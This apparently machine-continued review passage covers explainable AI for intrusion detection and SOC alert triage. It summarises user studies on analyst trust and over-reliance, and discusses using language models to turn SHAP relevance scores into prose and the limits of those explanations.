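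Researchers have more often measured whether explanations agree with analysts than whether they improve analysts' decisions. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) used a recurrent network to sort real alerts from a security operations centre by importance. Of the four explanation methods compared, DeepLIFT performed best, and its top features matched those that analysts had named. This match gives analysts more reason to trust the network, but those who already check these features may gain little from seeing them highlighted.

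*Too Much to Trust* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants wanted more context than a bare result on a dashboard. They were also willing to accept explained outputs from less accurate models if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This willingness could lead to over-reliance, since analysts may accept a wrong alert when its explanation is convincing. However, these are stated attitudes, and people may behave differently when they have a queue of alerts to clear.

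The user study in *ContextBuddy* (2025) measured the decisions participants made when classifying intrusion alerts alone and with an AI assistant that selected relevant features and explained its suggestions. In one condition, the assistant selected the features once; in the other, participants could keep adjusting which features they saw.

| Condition | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
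|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 65.4% | 187 s |
| One selection | 86.5% | 142 s |
| Adjustable selection | 65.4% | 183 s |

The assistant alone was right 75% of the time. Participants did better than that with a single selection, so they did not merely copy its answers. The benefit disappeared with adjustable features, perhaps because more control and more information distracted participants from the assistant's useful suggestions.

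The study is small, and its participants were not SOC analysts. Each person classified four alerts per condition. The percentages are consistent with 13 participants, which would mean 45 correct answers out of 52 in the best condition and 34 in each of the others. Times also varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 100 seconds. The assistant supplied a suggestion, a selection of features and an explanation together, so the study does not show whether the explanation caused the gain.

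In a larger trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) assigned 167 security analysts to three groups with the same task of sorting 25 emails. The control group of 52 received the emails in random order. A second group of 59 received them in an order based on an AI agent's verdicts, but without any mention of AI. The third group of 56 received them in the same order and also saw the verdicts and short reasons. Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of seeing AI advice from the effect of a better-ordered queue.

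The trial included wrong verdicts because over-reliance cannot show up if the agent is always right. Analysts in the third group learned that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. In a queue of 25, this is consistent with one false alarm and one missed attack, so each analyst would have had only two chances to follow the agent into an error. The trial also presented the verdicts and reasons together, so it would need a fourth group that saw only the verdicts to measure what the reasons contribute.

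*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compares four styles of explanation and counts how often people change their first judgment after reading one. That count is informative only if it distinguishes corrected mistakes from new ones. The study's recommendations came from a fixed template, so it tests how explanations are presented, not whether they are faithful to a detector. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out that experiments on how such signals affect analysts' decisions are still rare, especially where a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

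### Putting relevance scores into prose

Language models can make relevance scores easier to read. *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simple procedure that is not specific to security. A program lists each feature with its SHAP value, adds an instruction to explain the features' importance for the prediction, and sends the text to a model such as GPT-4. In *HiFi-XAI*, Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues propose a framework for intrusion detection that uses a language model and takes fidelity into account.

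Another approach is to give the traffic itself to a language model. *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (2024) investigates whether such models can detect malicious flows and explain their reasoning. The explanation could include knowledge about attacks that feature scores don't contain. But if another detector raised the alert, the language model's explanation is a separate assessment of the traffic and may be unrelated to what triggered the alert.

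A written explanation based on relevance scores can be wrong because the scores misrepresent the detector or because the text misreports the scores. For the flow with a TTL of 254, a score can show at most that the detector relied on that value. A language model might add that the value indicates forged packets, which sounds expert but has no basis in the score. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly states that SHAP values in forensic reports describe statistical relationships and cannot by themselves prove malicious intent.

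A program can check whether the text names the highest-scoring features and gets the direction of their effects right. The reasons that the model adds are harder to check. One test would be to shuffle the scores among the features, generate a new text and show both versions to analysts. If they found both equally convincing, their confidence in the text would not depend on whether it described the detector accurately.
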